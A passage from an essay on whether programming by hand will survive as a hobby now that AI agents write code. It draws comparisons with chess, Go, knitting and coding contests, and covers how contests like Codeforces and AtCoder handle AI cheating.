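In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, David Heinemeier Hansson describes his feelings about AI as "100% pure, unadulterated joy", though he had looked like one of the craft-lovers. He created Ruby on Rails, a widely used system for building websites, and was known for more than 20 years for his carefully handwritten Ruby code. He disliked earlier tools that tried to finish his lines, but changed his mind in late November 2025, when an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 produced code uncannily close to what he would have written. He wrote none of the code by hand in the latest version of Omarchy, his version of the Linux operating system.

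Hansson is the chief technology officer of a software company and says he feels no threat from AI, so his joy isn't a good guide to how a junior developer looking for work feels. But his case counts against the idea that AI merely reveals what people always wanted, because he loved writing Ruby and then came to love something else more.

Less famous programmers report similar experiences. One of Nadel's readers had always wanted to be a great hacker but spent his career getting other people's code to compile. He is now making a small AI-controlled spider robot, which he says would otherwise have taken him another 30 years of learning. Another gets a "dopamine hit" from planning a product, directing the agent and seeing the product come to life within weeks.

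In *Coding nostalgia*, Manton Reece responds to Lawson's lines about holding code like clay and chasing bugs at night with "I don't miss that." He has fond memories of coding late at night but thinks they are really memories of being young. If he could go back, he would write less code and spend more time with his children.

If Reece is right about the nostalgia, hand coding should appeal mostly to people who remember doing it in their twenties, and the hobby would die out with them. But a 23-year-old who writes compilers for fun, and is too young for that nostalgia, told Lawson that he hates AI in programming and that no robot will replace his relationship with his projects. He is only one person, so his example can't show much about his generation.

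### Has AI made programming less enjoyable?

Surveys give mixed results on how programmers have felt since agents became common. The table compares Stack Overflow's 2025 survey with its *Developer Survey 2026*.

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy at work | 24.5% | 22.2% |
| Not happy at work | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| Favourable to AI tools | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Very favourable to AI tools | 22.9% | 31.6% |

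Programmers became slightly less happy at work in the same year that they became keener on AI. Both changes could be real, since a developer might enjoy working with an agent and still worry about being laid off, and both feelings affect how happy they say they are at work. Different people also answer the survey each year, so small changes may reflect who took part.

Among daily users of AI, 71 per cent view it favourably, a higher share than among respondents overall, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). People may come to like AI by using it, or those who dislike it may avoid it when they can.

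Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,463 developers that ran from July to September, comes closer to measuring enjoyment. About half of those who answered a question on their state of mind had recently had trouble focusing on tasks they used to enjoy, and about two-thirds had less motivation or interest for work. Devographics had never asked the question before, so these figures can't be compared with 2022. Nearly one in ten respondents had also lost a job in the previous nine months, which would make anyone's work less enjoyable.

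The best way to test whether using AI changes how much programmers enjoy coding without it would be to follow the same programmers before and after they adopt AI, or to assign AI use at random, as METR did to measure speed. When METR tried to repeat its trial, many developers were reluctant to work without AI. That may be a sign that they enjoy coding by hand less, but the tasks were real work they wanted to finish, and they may still enjoy coding by hand in their free time.

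### Unnecessary obstacles

The argument for hand coding surviving as a hobby is that people who love the craft enjoy writing code themselves. A machine's ability to write the same code doesn't change what that is like, so they still have the same reason to do it.

The philosopher Bernard Suits offered a theory of why people would choose a slow way of doing something. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but accepts rules that require the less efficient method of hitting it with a club because those rules make the game possible.

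Suits's full definition has four parts, and all of them fit an evening of hand coding:

- A goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball in a hole or a program that works.
- Means that the rules permit, such as a keyboard and a manual.
- Rules that ban a more efficient way of reaching the goal, here by forbidding code from an AI system.
- Acceptance of those rules because they make the activity possible.

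By this definition, a programmer who wrote a delivery fee function for an employer in 2015 wasn't playing a game. Writing the function by hand was a necessary obstacle, because no machine could write it from a description. Coding agents now can, so ordinary hand coding can be a game in Suits's sense for the first time.

Even before AI agents, hobbyists wrote programs they had no practical need for. The 23-year-old who writes compilers could have downloaded an excellent one for free, as programmers have been able to do for decades, so needing one can't be why he started. An agent that can write one for him gives him no new reason to stop.

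Hobbyists can also choose their own rules. *Coding Without AI Will Become a Hobby* describes hypothetical parties where people pick a small project and build it without AI, but may ask each other for help or search Stack Overflow. A stricter group could ban libraries. Nadel is more relaxed, saying "It's my hobby and I get to make the rules." He let AI build nearly all of a small tool for colouring code on web pages, because he would never have put in the effort himself. Many hobbyists will probably write the parts they enjoy and leave the rest to AI.

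Suits's theory explains how choosing a slower method can make sense, but it doesn't predict which games people will play. Adding figures on a comptometer, a mechanical calculator, would also count as a game under his theory, but it never became a popular hobby. Coding has better prospects because it offers puzzles and absorption, though these may not be enough if much of the hobby's appeal came from other things.

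### When the hobby no longer helps at work

Nadel says that for 25 years his coding hobby was a "four-way win" for his work, home, community and self. Experimenting with an obscure language feature made him happy in the evening, gave him something to discuss with other programmers and helped him at work, sometimes immediately and sometimes years later. It never seemed wasteful. Now that AI generates the code at work, he thinks his explorations of syntax no longer matter there. Coding has become, like gardening or the crossword, "a self-care luxury" for when he has free time.

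He argues that coding, which used to serve several purposes at once, now has to compete for his time on enjoyment alone, though he doesn't claim it has become less enjoyable. Suppose a programmer would pay $30 for the pleasure of an evening's coding and $20 for the benefit to her career, and that an evening of playing the guitar is worth $40 to her. She codes, because $50 is more than $40. If the career benefit disappears, she plays the guitar instead, even though coding is as pleasant as before. The argument for survival is right that she still has a reason to code, but that reason may no longer be strong enough.

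Career benefits were part of the attraction for many people. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of respondents said they coded outside work for professional development or online courses, 19 per cent did freelance work and 15 per cent were trying to build a business. Respondents could choose several answers, so many of those who called it a hobby may also have had one of these reasons. One of Nadel's readers said she would probably give up coding if it became only a hobby, because she gets as much joy from making things out of wood or fibre.

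Nadel may be exaggerating the loss. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who worked without AI were better at finding errors afterwards, so coding by hand in the evening can still help at work, at least until agents need much less checking. According to Stack Overflow, 52 per cent of developers are still learning new coding skills, although 79 per cent want to improve their AI skills.

Separating coding from work can also be a relief. Nadel spent eight months wondering how to justify writing code by hand. Once he decided it was a hobby, he had to justify it only to himself.

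The community is harder to replace. A beginner who sends a correction to an open-source project needs somebody who will read the code and care about it. If most maintainers leave reviewing corrections to agents, hobbyists may have to seek each other out, as model railway enthusiasts do. One way would be to hold parties like those in the Stanford essay, which are so far imaginary.

### When an agent could do it in a minute

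Knowing that an agent could write a program may spoil the experience of writing it. Nadel says he sometimes loses interest in an idea once he realises he could quickly generate the program with AI. One of his readers bought a Pebble smartwatch to write watch faces for it, but then had no enthusiasm for doing so. He could have written them without AI, but "it just didn't seem worth it", and he would rather play music or work with his dogs and donkeys.

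It isn't clear what went wrong for him. Perhaps he mostly wanted the watch faces and did the work only to get them. In that case he was never going to code by hand for its own sake, and the hobby has lost to AI someone it had attracted by accident. Or perhaps he wanted the challenge, but it felt like a challenge only when there was no other way. A walker can enjoy a hard climb less after finding a car park at the top, although the path is just as steep. For people like that, the second step of the argument for survival is false, because the machine's ability changes what the activity is like.

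People differ in this respect. Nadel himself points to chess, which remains very popular although computers beat everyone. Crossword solvers can look up any answer on their phones, but most prefer to work it out themselves.

A more practical problem is the temptation to use AI. A golfer who drops the ball into the hole by hand has to do it in front of the other players, but someone coding alone can get the answer to a bug by typing one sentence, and nobody will know. Hobbyists can make this harder for themselves. One of Nadel's readers keeps AI switched off in his editing program because it feels "too much like a cheat code" and he ends up learning less. Another, aged 57, is thinking of buying a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with no built-in AI agent, to learn the language BASIC. Coding with friends would also help, since it is embarrassing to cheat in front of them.

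Towards the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a utopia in which machines supply everything people need, so those who want to build houses or do science can only do so as a game. The book's main character, a philosophical grasshopper, thinks this would be an ideal life. But he also has a vision in which many people can't bear it, because they need to believe they are doing something useful. They start to convince themselves that houses built by people are better than those made by machines.

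*Coding Without AI Will Become a Hobby* argues that handwritten code is fun, belongs to its writer, and is better than AI's code, which it says tends to be bigger than necessary and full of parts that its owner doesn't understand. That may often be true today, but better code is a risky reason to take up the hobby, because the next model might write shorter and cleaner code than the hobbyist does. Someone who codes to outdo AI would then lose their reason for doing it, unlike someone who enjoys the puzzle.

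A hobby alone doesn't have to satisfy a person's need to be useful. Someone who spends the day working out what software a hospital needs can easily tolerate doing nothing useful for an evening. Suits's worry would be much more serious for programmers who had also lost their day jobs.

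## What happened to chess, knitting and coding contests

Chess and knitting are the usual examples of skills that people kept practising after machines became better or cheaper at them. The most popular chess website has 250 million registered accounts, nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion, and knitters have competed with machines for more than four centuries. But chess and textiles offer very different lessons for anyone who hopes to be paid for their skill. Organisers of coding contests are also finding it harder than chess organisers to keep machines out.

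### Chess since Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A free program on a phone can now beat any human. No reliable count exists of the world's chess players in 1997, so the best evidence of how the game's popularity has changed since then is the growth of Chess.com. The site had one million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014, 100 million in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, according to its *Chess Stats*. It has since passed 250 million, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026).

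These totals include people who tried the site once years ago and never came back. *State of Chess* (2026) gives a better measure of activity. On 17 February 2026, people played about 23 million games against each other on Chess.com. Each game has two players, so even if everyone who played that day had played ten games, that would be about 4.6 million people.

Phones, streaming and the pandemic probably explain most of the growth, but computers being better at chess didn't prevent it. Chess.com links a boom in India in 2024 to Gukesh Dommaraju, who became the youngest world champion in history that year. He inspired new players even though a chess app on any phone could have beaten him.

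Professional chess has grown too, though it supports few people. The Champions Chess Tour, an online event, had a record $2 million prize pool in 2023, according to Sherwood News. Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 for first place at the Esports World Cup in 2025.

Some of the best-known chess professionals now earn money from an audience rather than from prizes. When Sherwood News counted, Levy Rozman had 5 million YouTube subscribers and Hikaru Nakamura had 2.3 million. Nakamura is one of the strongest players in the world and Rozman is much weaker, so viewers evidently want someone who makes the game fun to follow, which a program doesn't do just by playing better than both of them.

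Chess is a poor guide to programmers' pay, however, because employers pay most programmers for programs they want, whereas no company ever bought chess moves to use them. Chess professionals have always lived on prizes, lessons, books and exhibitions, all of which depend on other people's interest in the game. Deep Blue could have damaged that interest, but no employer could replace Kasparov with a cheaper machine and get the same product.

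### How chess organisers catch cheats

Strong chess programs made cheating easy. In a tournament hall, organisers can respond by searching players, banning phones and having arbiters watch the boards. When someone still comes under suspicion, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) follows a process much like a court's. FIDE's *EDC Case no. 2 2026* (2026) describes a case from a festival in Ljubljana in spring 2025. The federation's Fair Play Commission investigated and reported to the ethics commission that December, and the accused player could respond in January.

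Online chess sites can't search players, so they look for evidence of cheating in the games. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in programming contests, describes a method developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. The method compares a player's moves with those a chess program would choose, and then with what the player's rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, would predict.

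Suppose that players with a certain rating choose the program's favourite move half the time. Over ten games of 40 moves each, luck would typically shift that share by about

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, if each move were independent of the others. A player who matched the program on 65 per cent of moves would be six times that far above the expected share. Human experts then review the games, because among millions of honest players a few will look suspicious by chance.

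From January to March 2025, Chess.com analysed about 20 million games a day and closed about 314,000 accounts for cheating, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. Thirty-four belonged to titled players, who have earned a rank such as grandmaster. About 28,000 people appealed, and roughly 56 (0.2 per cent) succeeded. The site still closes accounts at a similar rate, with 130,000 closed in March 2026, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2026).

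Chess.com's account closures amount to only 0.3 per cent of its monthly active users, according to TarjeiJS in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. Some cheats surely go undetected. But most games have only rating points at stake, and a player who loses to a cheat can start another game a minute later.

In September 2025 Chess.com began requiring everyone in its regular prize events, including the more than 400 players in each edition of Titled Tuesday, to run monitoring software called Proctor while playing at home, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2025). The November *Fair Play Update* (2025) reported significantly fewer cheating cases in those events, and nearly all the titled players caught were cheating in ordinary games. Chess.com is judging its own product, and cheats may have got better at hiding, but the shift towards unmonitored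 games is what one would expect if monitoring worked.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players had less time to get used to losing to computers. In 2006, the best Go programs were still no match for a professional. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019 at 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player again, there was an entity he could not defeat, and he later said that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

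A machine's ability did change what playing Go was like for Lee, as it changed coding for the programmer who bought a Pebble watch and then lost interest in writing watch faces. Lee had spent his life trying to be the best player, and that goal no longer meant what it had. An amateur who has never been the best even locally doesn't suffer that loss.

Other professional Go players made markedly better decisions after programs overtook humans, and they also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported this in a 2023 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which used a Go program to score 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. Since a program did the scoring, a player who copies the openings that programs rate highest will score well almost by definition. But the players had to choose their moves without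 help during games, so they had learned something they could use alone.

Go as an institution has done less well. In 2024 Myongji University in South Korea decided to close its Go department, which had offered degrees since 1997. The university cited its finances and the shrinking number of players. AlphaGo probably explains little of this, because Go had been losing players in Japan for decades before 2016 and young South Koreans had taken up video games. Still, Go had no boom like the one in chess. A former world programming champion whom Pan and colleagues interviewed sees Go as an encouraging example, because its tournaments carried on and online platforms stayed credible. That is compatible with the decline, since a game can keep its champions and tournaments while fewer children learn it.

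### Lace, weaving and knitting

Textiles are a better guide to what happens when customers pay for the product. The historian George Henry Wood estimated that Britain's cotton industry had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, 43,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Growing demand for cheap cloth created factory jobs, as it did in America, but it did not sustain weaving by hand.

The web developer Abbey Perini, who knits and crochets, describes a similar case in RedMonk's *Where Crochet Meets Code*. During the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, up to 20,000 girls earned money by crocheting lace, which sold across Europe and America. Whole families took up the work and kept their designs secret from competitors. The trade lasted until manufacturers learned to mass-produce lace.

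Perini also describes how work changed for weavers who kept their jobs. The Jacquard loom read its patterns from punched cards, so weavers who had once encoded the patterns now mostly worked a pedal. Manufacturers were unimpressed at first because the loom was inflexible and physically demanding, and saved time mainly when they changed the pattern. People still had to design the patterns and punch the cards, but that work was separate from weaving.

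Hand knitting also declined as a trade, and it now has far more hobbyists than professionals. If programming becomes like knitting, as Steinberger predicts, the outlook is poor for pay but fairly good otherwise. Ravelry, a website where knitters and crocheters share patterns, had about nine million registered accounts by 2020. Perini says yarn shop owners remember scraping by until the site appeared in 2007, when suddenly everyone wanted to learn. She thinks most knitters and crocheters are now between 25 and 35. Her impression comes from talking to shop owners, not from a survey, but it suggests that such hobbies can attract people too young to remember the old trade.

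The knitting revival came more than 400 years after the first knitting machine, which dates from 1589. Knitters got a better way to find patterns and each other, which seems to have mattered much more than anything that happened in factories.

Few people make a living from knitting by hand. A jumper that takes 40 hours would have to sell for $600 plus the cost of the yarn to pay its maker $15 an hour. The people Perini describes as earning money mostly earn it from other knitters, by designing and editing patterns, dyeing yarn in small batches or running shops. Much of the money in chess also comes from people who play it. If hand coding becomes a similar hobby, a few people could earn money by teaching it, writing puzzles or running contests, but hardly anyone would earn money by writing code by hand.

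### Why some skills survive as pastimes

Four things seem to have helped these skills survive: chess has rules that exclude machines, spectators can follow the games, knitting produces an object worth keeping, and both are cheap to start. Hand weaving also produces something worth keeping, but a floor loom can cost thousands of dollars and fill half a room, which may be one reason fewer people weave than knit as a hobby.

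People cite chess and knitting because they survived, so anyone who looks only at those two will overestimate a skill's chances. The comptometer operators' skill did not survive, and shorthand, a way of writing speech quickly using strokes that stand for sounds, mostly did not either. For much of the twentieth century, offices hired secretaries who could take dictation in shorthand. A beginner needed only a pencil and a textbook, the skill took a long time to master, and champions competed in speed contests. Dictation machines and word processors then removed most of the demand. Some reporters still use shorthand, but few people write it for fun.

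| | Chess | Knitting | Shorthand | Hand coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that exclude machines | Yes | Not needed | In contests | In contests, with weak enforcement online |
| A performance others can follow | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| A cheap start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An object worth keeping | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |

On this comparison, being cheap to start and having contests weren't enough to save shorthand, which lacked the spectators of chess and the jumpers that knitting produces. Hand coding has both spectators and a useful product, but in a weaker form. Contests have live scoreboards, but a spectator has to be a good programmer to see why a solution is clever. A finished program can be useful for years, but it may stop working when the system it runs on changes, and an agent can produce one that does the same thing. RedMonk's conversation with Perini ends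 by contrasting making something physical with doing work that disappears when the laptop closes.

Four examples can't establish a law, and crosswords are an obvious exception. Millions of people solve them, though they have few spectators and leave nothing behind except a filled-in grid. Solvers enjoy them and have a supply of fresh puzzles at a suitable level of difficulty. Coding puzzles may be recreational programming's best chance, because a small one takes an evening and doesn't require the years of practice that large programs do.

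### AtCoder and Codeforces rewrite their rules

Competitive programming is the closest thing coding has to chess. Contestants get a set of problems and a time limit, and an automatic judge runs each program they submit against hidden tests. On Codeforces, the largest site, a typical round has about five problems and lasts about two hours. Pan and colleagues collected the records of 336 rated rounds from 2022 to 2025, which had 4.8 million entries, or about 14,400 per round.

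In September 2024 the site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, announced restrictions on using AI to solve problems during rounds. Contestants could still use it freely for practice. Of the 207 contestants who answered Pan and colleagues' survey, 89 per cent agreed that using AI in an official contest was essentially cheating, but only about 61 per cent trusted organisers to enforce the rules fairly.

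AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs two kinds of coding contest, has changed its rules several times as AI improved. In algorithm contests, a program either solves a problem or doesn't. Heuristic contests use problems, such as planning delivery routes, that nobody can solve perfectly in the time available, so the site ranks programs by how good their answers are.

AtCoder at first exempted its harder algorithm contests from its AI ban. It dropped the exemption for one of them in *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*, because AI could by then solve many of the easier problems. In October 2025, it extended the ban to the AtCoder Grand Contest in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement*.

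The detailed rules in AtCoder (2025) show how much of ordinary programming now involves AI. Contestants may have AI translate a problem into their own language, but only with a prompt the site prescribes word for word. They may not ask AI why their program fails to compile, or have it convert their Python to another language. They may search the web, but should try not to look at any AI summary above the results.

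The heuristic contests had looser rules on AI. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* welcomed AI as a support for human creativity and restricted only automatically generating many candidate programs and selecting among them. That distinction became hard to apply. In July 2026, AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* noted that some chat services had begun to test and improve a program repeatedly in response to an ordinary request, so a contestant could break the rule without knowing it.

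A month later the site banned most AI use in short heuristic contests, starting on 29 August. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two reasons. Given only the problem statement, AI could now come up with ideas, write the code and improve it, so a contestant's own thinking mattered less. People who could afford more expensive AI plans also had an advantage. The site still allows certain tools that complete a line or block of code, because heuristic programs are long and tedious to type in full.

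AtCoder plans to have one division of its long contests for humans only and another in which it assumes contestants will use AI. It doesn't want to keep tightening the rules forever, because it expects fewer and fewer people to write a lot of code without AI. It may eventually offer contestants an official AI service with the same spending limit for everyone. Chess also has separate events for players with computer help, but the human game remained the main one. AtCoder seems much less sure that human-only contests will remain the main ones in programming.

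### Why online coding contests are harder to protect than a chess hall

The security of a coding contest depends mainly on where contestants compete. The big on-site contests are about as secure as chess tournaments played in a hall. Pan and colleagues report that organisers of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university students, and the International Olympiad in Informatics search contestants at the door and have them work on a local network with no internet access. At home, a contestant can run an AI agent on a second laptop.

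Online chess has that problem too, but chess sites have much better evidence. Ten games provide hundreds of moves to compare with a chess engine's choices, while a coding round provides about five submissions. A correct solution isn't suspicious, because an honest expert may find the same algorithm as an AI. Contest sites have traditionally looked for submissions that resemble each other too closely. This check fails against language models, which can write the same solution in many different styles, and a cheat can also delete the comments and rename the variables. One problem setter told Pan and colleagues about users who had relied on AI in thirty contests without triggering any automatic alarms.

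A chess player also needs only the board on the screen, while a programmer needs an editor, a compiler and usually documentation, and companies have been adding AI to all of these. Codeforces could require monitoring software like Chess.com's, or a locked-down editor. A platform official interviewed for the study objected that such software would be expensive to maintain around the world, would break on some people's computers and would start an arms race with cheats. A two-hour contest also leaves plenty of time to read an AI's solution and retype it, whereas many online chess games last only a few minutes.

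Official penalties on Codeforces are rare, but changes in how contestants submit solutions suggest that the penalties miss a lot of cheating. Pan and colleagues found that the site removed 2 to 3 per cent of entrants from rounds in its two lowest divisions, about 1.8 per cent in the second division and 0.18 per cent in the first. These rates did not jump after the 2024 rule. However, more contestants submitted solutions in Python, and many more submitted them at suspiciously regular intervals. Neither change proves that any individual used AI.

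After the Codeforces round Goodbye 2025, a contestant called ink65536 moved up from 3,141st place to 3,017th because Codeforces had disqualified 124 people with better results, about 4 per cent of everyone ahead. The contestant blamed AI for all 124 disqualifications, though some of those people may have copied from friends. Um_nik, who coordinated another round, wrote that nobody can completely prevent cheating with AI in online contests, and that honest participants will have to accept it.

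Computer security contests have similar trouble. CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, runs a contest in which students break into deliberately vulnerable programs. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) reports that from 2023, and increasingly through 2025 and into 2026, students more quickly solved challenges that used to take a long time, and more of them attempted categories in which novices had rarely succeeded. Better teaching could explain some of this, but the timing is consistent with students using AI.

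A high Codeforces rating can help someone get a job, so contestants have a reason to cheat that most amateur chess players don't. If employers stop paying people to code by hand, that reason should weaken. The contests would then be smaller, perhaps with less cheating.

### Advent of Code gives up its leaderboard

Advent of Code is a series of Christmas-themed puzzles that appears every December. Its creator, Eric Wastl, tells people not to use AI but doesn't try to detect it. He compares using it to sending a friend to the gym and expecting to get stronger yourself. In 2025, after ten years, he also removed the global leaderboard, which ranked the fastest solvers in the world, and cut the number of puzzle days from 25 to 12.

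*2025's 'Advent of Code' Event Chooses Tradition Over AI* (Cassel, 2025) presents the end of the leaderboard as a way to discourage AI. Wastl doesn't mention AI in his own explanation. He says that the leaderboard caused stress, that some people attacked the site to gain an advantage, and that many others wrongly concluded from their times that they were bad programmers. He shortened the event because writing the puzzles took so much of his free time. AI would have made the global rankings meaningless anyway, but the event has other weaknesses as a model for the hobby, including its dependence on one man's free time.

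People can still race on private leaderboards, where each group sets its own rules about AI. Like friendly chess games, these races work because people rarely cheat against friends they will see again. Advent of Code (2026), which began this week, has no global leaderboard either.

Participation has fallen a long way. In Advent of Code (2022), 110,075 people completed both halves of the eighth day's puzzle. The number dropped to 80,559 in Advent of Code (2023) and 78,271 in Advent of Code (2024), then to 56,398 in Advent of Code (2025), about half the 2022 figure. The number who got to the end rose over the same period:

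| Year | Puzzle days | Completed day 8 | Completed the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 110,075 | 14,072 |
| 2023 | 25 | 80,559 | 12,943 |
| 2024 | 25 | 78,271 | 17,620 |
| 2025 | 12 | 56,398 | 21,011 |

Old puzzles stay online, so people have had longer to finish the earlier ones, and the eighth puzzle isn't equally hard every year. Neither seems likely to explain a fall of half. If many people were handing the puzzles to AI, completions would probably rise, so it looks as if fewer people are taking part. Wastl says people use the puzzles to prepare for job interviews and as training or coursework, as well as for fun. Those who came for their careers now have less reason to take part, as Nadel found with his own experiments.

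The last column is hard to interpret because the calendar got shorter, and reaching day 12 takes much less stamina than reaching day 25. Easier puzzles or AI could explain the increase in 2024, when there were still 25 days. Even so, 169,089 people completed the first day's puzzle in 2025, with no prize and no public ranking. That is a small number compared with chess, but a respectable one for a hobby that requires some programming.

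### Two game-making contests close

Contests for finished games have fared worse. The Atari Homebrew Awards, which honour new games that hobbyists write for old Atari consoles, were due to be held for the ninth time this year. In November the organiser, James, who runs the ZeroPage Homebrew channel, cancelled them. He wrote that AI could now "create full games without writing a single line of code" (McFerran, 2026, *'I Saw No Path Forward'*). Some developers were releasing several games a week.

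*Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games* (Gach, 2026) reports that the awards' organizer was never going to accept games made entirely by AI. He found it harder to decide how much AI use to allow in a game's music, art or code. He also had no way to check whether developers kept to a limit, so he would have had to rely on their honesty. Detection software might have flagged innocent people, and the community might have started hunting for culprits.

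The Australian STEM Videogame Challenge, in which school pupils had designed games alone or in small teams for 12 years, ended the same month for much the same reason. Cathy Zemaitis, of the organisation that ran it, said that AI had made it "harder to judge what students made themselves" (Parrish, 2026, *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop*). One parent wrote that their teenage son, who had met regularly with friends for several years to work on their entries, was visibly gutted by the news.

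Making these games is more like knitting than playing chess, because people work on them at home over weeks or months and a judge sees only the result, while a chess player sits in front of an opponent. Nobody can tell for certain from a jumper whether its maker used a machine, but knitters rarely need to know, because most of them aren't competing. The hobbyists who make Atari games can also carry on without an awards ceremony, and James plans to keep playing their games on his channel. The pupils lost more, because the contest had brought them together.

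### Coding in the same room

Contests held in person have changed least. The University of Oxford's *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest* (2026) reports that 139 teams from 75 universities in 13 countries competed in the ICPC's Northwestern European regional round on 29 November. Each team had three students, who share one computer under ICPC rules. One of Oxford's teams solved 10 of the 12 problems and came fourth.

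At three students per team, that is 417 people, compared with an average of 14,400 entries in a Codeforces round. Meeting in person keeps AI out, but it requires travel, a hall and a weekend, so the contests are much smaller. Contestants still use AI to prepare, as Go professionals do. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 43 per cent said they used language models at least occasionally in training, and the strongest contestants used them least.

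Chess has clubs and weekend tournaments for amateurs of every age, many run by volunteers in rented rooms. Programmers have few equivalents, because until recently they didn't need to meet in person to know that a human had written the code. Some game jams do bring people together to build a game in a weekend, but the ICPC is only for university students.

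## Hand-written code as art, and who would pay for it

In November 1974 Donald Knuth received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and used his lecture to defend the title of his best-known books, *The Art of Computer Programming*. Fifteen years earlier, the editors of a computing journal had written that programming must go "from an art to a disciplined science". Knuth (1974) answered in *Computer Programming as an Art* that programming was by then both an art and a science, and that each helped the other.

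In its oldest sense, art means skill. Knuth described science as knowledge that people understand so well that they can teach it to a computer, and called dealing with anything they understand less well an art. Coding agents don't fit this distinction neatly, because they have automated most of the writing of code but learned it largely from examples people had written, without anyone first having to set out the rules of good programming. Knuth doubted that the researchers then working on "automatic programming" would ever completely succeed in building machines that write better programs than people can.

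He cared more about the modern sense of the word, in which artists make beautiful things. He said that writing a program could be like composing poetry or music, and that some programs were "genuine works of art" to read. In 1958 the text of SOAP II, an assembler by Stan Poley, thrilled him because it was much more elegant than the heavy-handed code he had been studying. The possibility of writing beautiful programs got him hooked on programming.

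Knuth considered practical qualities part of a program's beauty. He thought a good program works correctly, is easy to read and change, handles its users' mistakes gracefully and doesn't waste the computer's resources. He also noticed that people enjoy an achievement more when their tools are limited. The program he was proudest of was a compiler for a computer with 4,096 words of memory, or about 8 kilobytes.

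### A program that prints itself

Knuth recalled Stanford students getting excited about a puzzle, which was to write the shortest program that prints its own text. A well-known solution in Python takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Writing a program that prints its own code looks impossible at first. A program can print any text it holds between quotation marks, but this one also has to print the quotation marks and the command around them. Adding those to the text makes the program longer, so there is more to print, and so on forever.

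The solution is to use one piece of text twice. The first line stores a template as `s`. In the second line, `s % s` replaces the template's `%r` with a copy of the template in quotation marks. `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` becomes a single `%`. The result is exactly the program's two lines.

Programmers admire the self-printing program because it contains little except one surprising idea, which also matters outside puzzles. John von Neumann used the idea in the 1940s to explain how a machine could build a copy of itself. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they both copy and use as instructions. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, used a self-printing program in his Turing Award lecture to show how a compiler could secretly pass on a back door.

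A coding agent can produce these two lines in a second, and they are just as elegant as when a student works them out. So anyone who wants a human to write code must care about the person's skill, or about having some connection with the person, and not only about the code's beauty.

### Lawson and fast fashion

Nolan Lawson, who had earlier mourned the craft of coding, cares about both form and function. In *The diminished art of coding* (March 2026), he compared programming to architecture and carpentry, which combine the two. His evidence is how he felt when reviewing colleagues' code. Some of it was so masterly that he felt like the composer Salieri reading Mozart. When he read juniors' code, he saw how he could help them improve.

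He feels neither when he reviews code written by AI. He can sometimes tell whether Claude or OpenAI's Codex wrote it, but his mind wanders to what the person asked for. Correcting a function's name seems pointless to him, because the agent will probably undo the correction the next time it rewrites the code.

AI's code may be duller than the best human code, but Lawson also misses the juniors' clumsy code. Much of what he valued in code review therefore seems to have been contact with other programmers, which better AI code would not bring back.

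He compares software today to fast fashion, since people generate it, use it, throw it away and generate it again. A programmer directing agents is like a carpenter who now draws blueprints for an IKEA factory, where nobody minds if a few tables have splintered legs. Dash gives an economic reason for the same change, which is that code is now so cheap that an agent can discard bad attempts until one happens to work. Hardly anyone then cares whether the code is elegant.

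Lawson advises programmers to stop looking for art in coding. He worries that many of his generation got their artistic "fix" from their jobs and are taking up the new work without asking what they will lose. He has started painting, reading poetry and going to the ballet, and has picked up his guitar again. One of his readers felt that coding was an art, though he doubts anyone ever stopped to admire his code. He now makes linocut prints.

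This is sensible advice for somebody who wants an audience, but someone who codes for private enjoyment doesn't need one.

### Is directing agents a new art?

Lawson accepts that the new way of making software will have its own masters and styles. He can imagine an artist "wielding agent orchestrators like a paintbrush", though he doubts it will happen. Dash is more hopeful about the work itself. He thinks AI takes the most soulful parts of writing and painting away from people and leaves them the drudgery, but takes the drudgery away from coders and leaves them the soulful parts. In his view, coders become more like an orchestra's conductor than one of its violinists. He also recognises the grief of those who loved writing code by hand.

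Knuth offered a precedent that favours the optimists. Film-makers in the 1920s resisted sound because they were proud of what they could convey without it, but by 1974 directors had no wish to return to silent films because they knew they could make beautiful films with sound.

If directing coding agents is a craft that people can master, the best people should get better results than an AI system working alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *Creative destruction*. Each participant started with a plain black-and-white computer game, such as one resembling Tetris, and improved it by sending a coding agent three rounds of messages, playing the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model sent the same agent a single message, without playing the game or revising it. Other participants then said how much of their own money they would pay to play the new version for at least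 a minute instead of the plain one.

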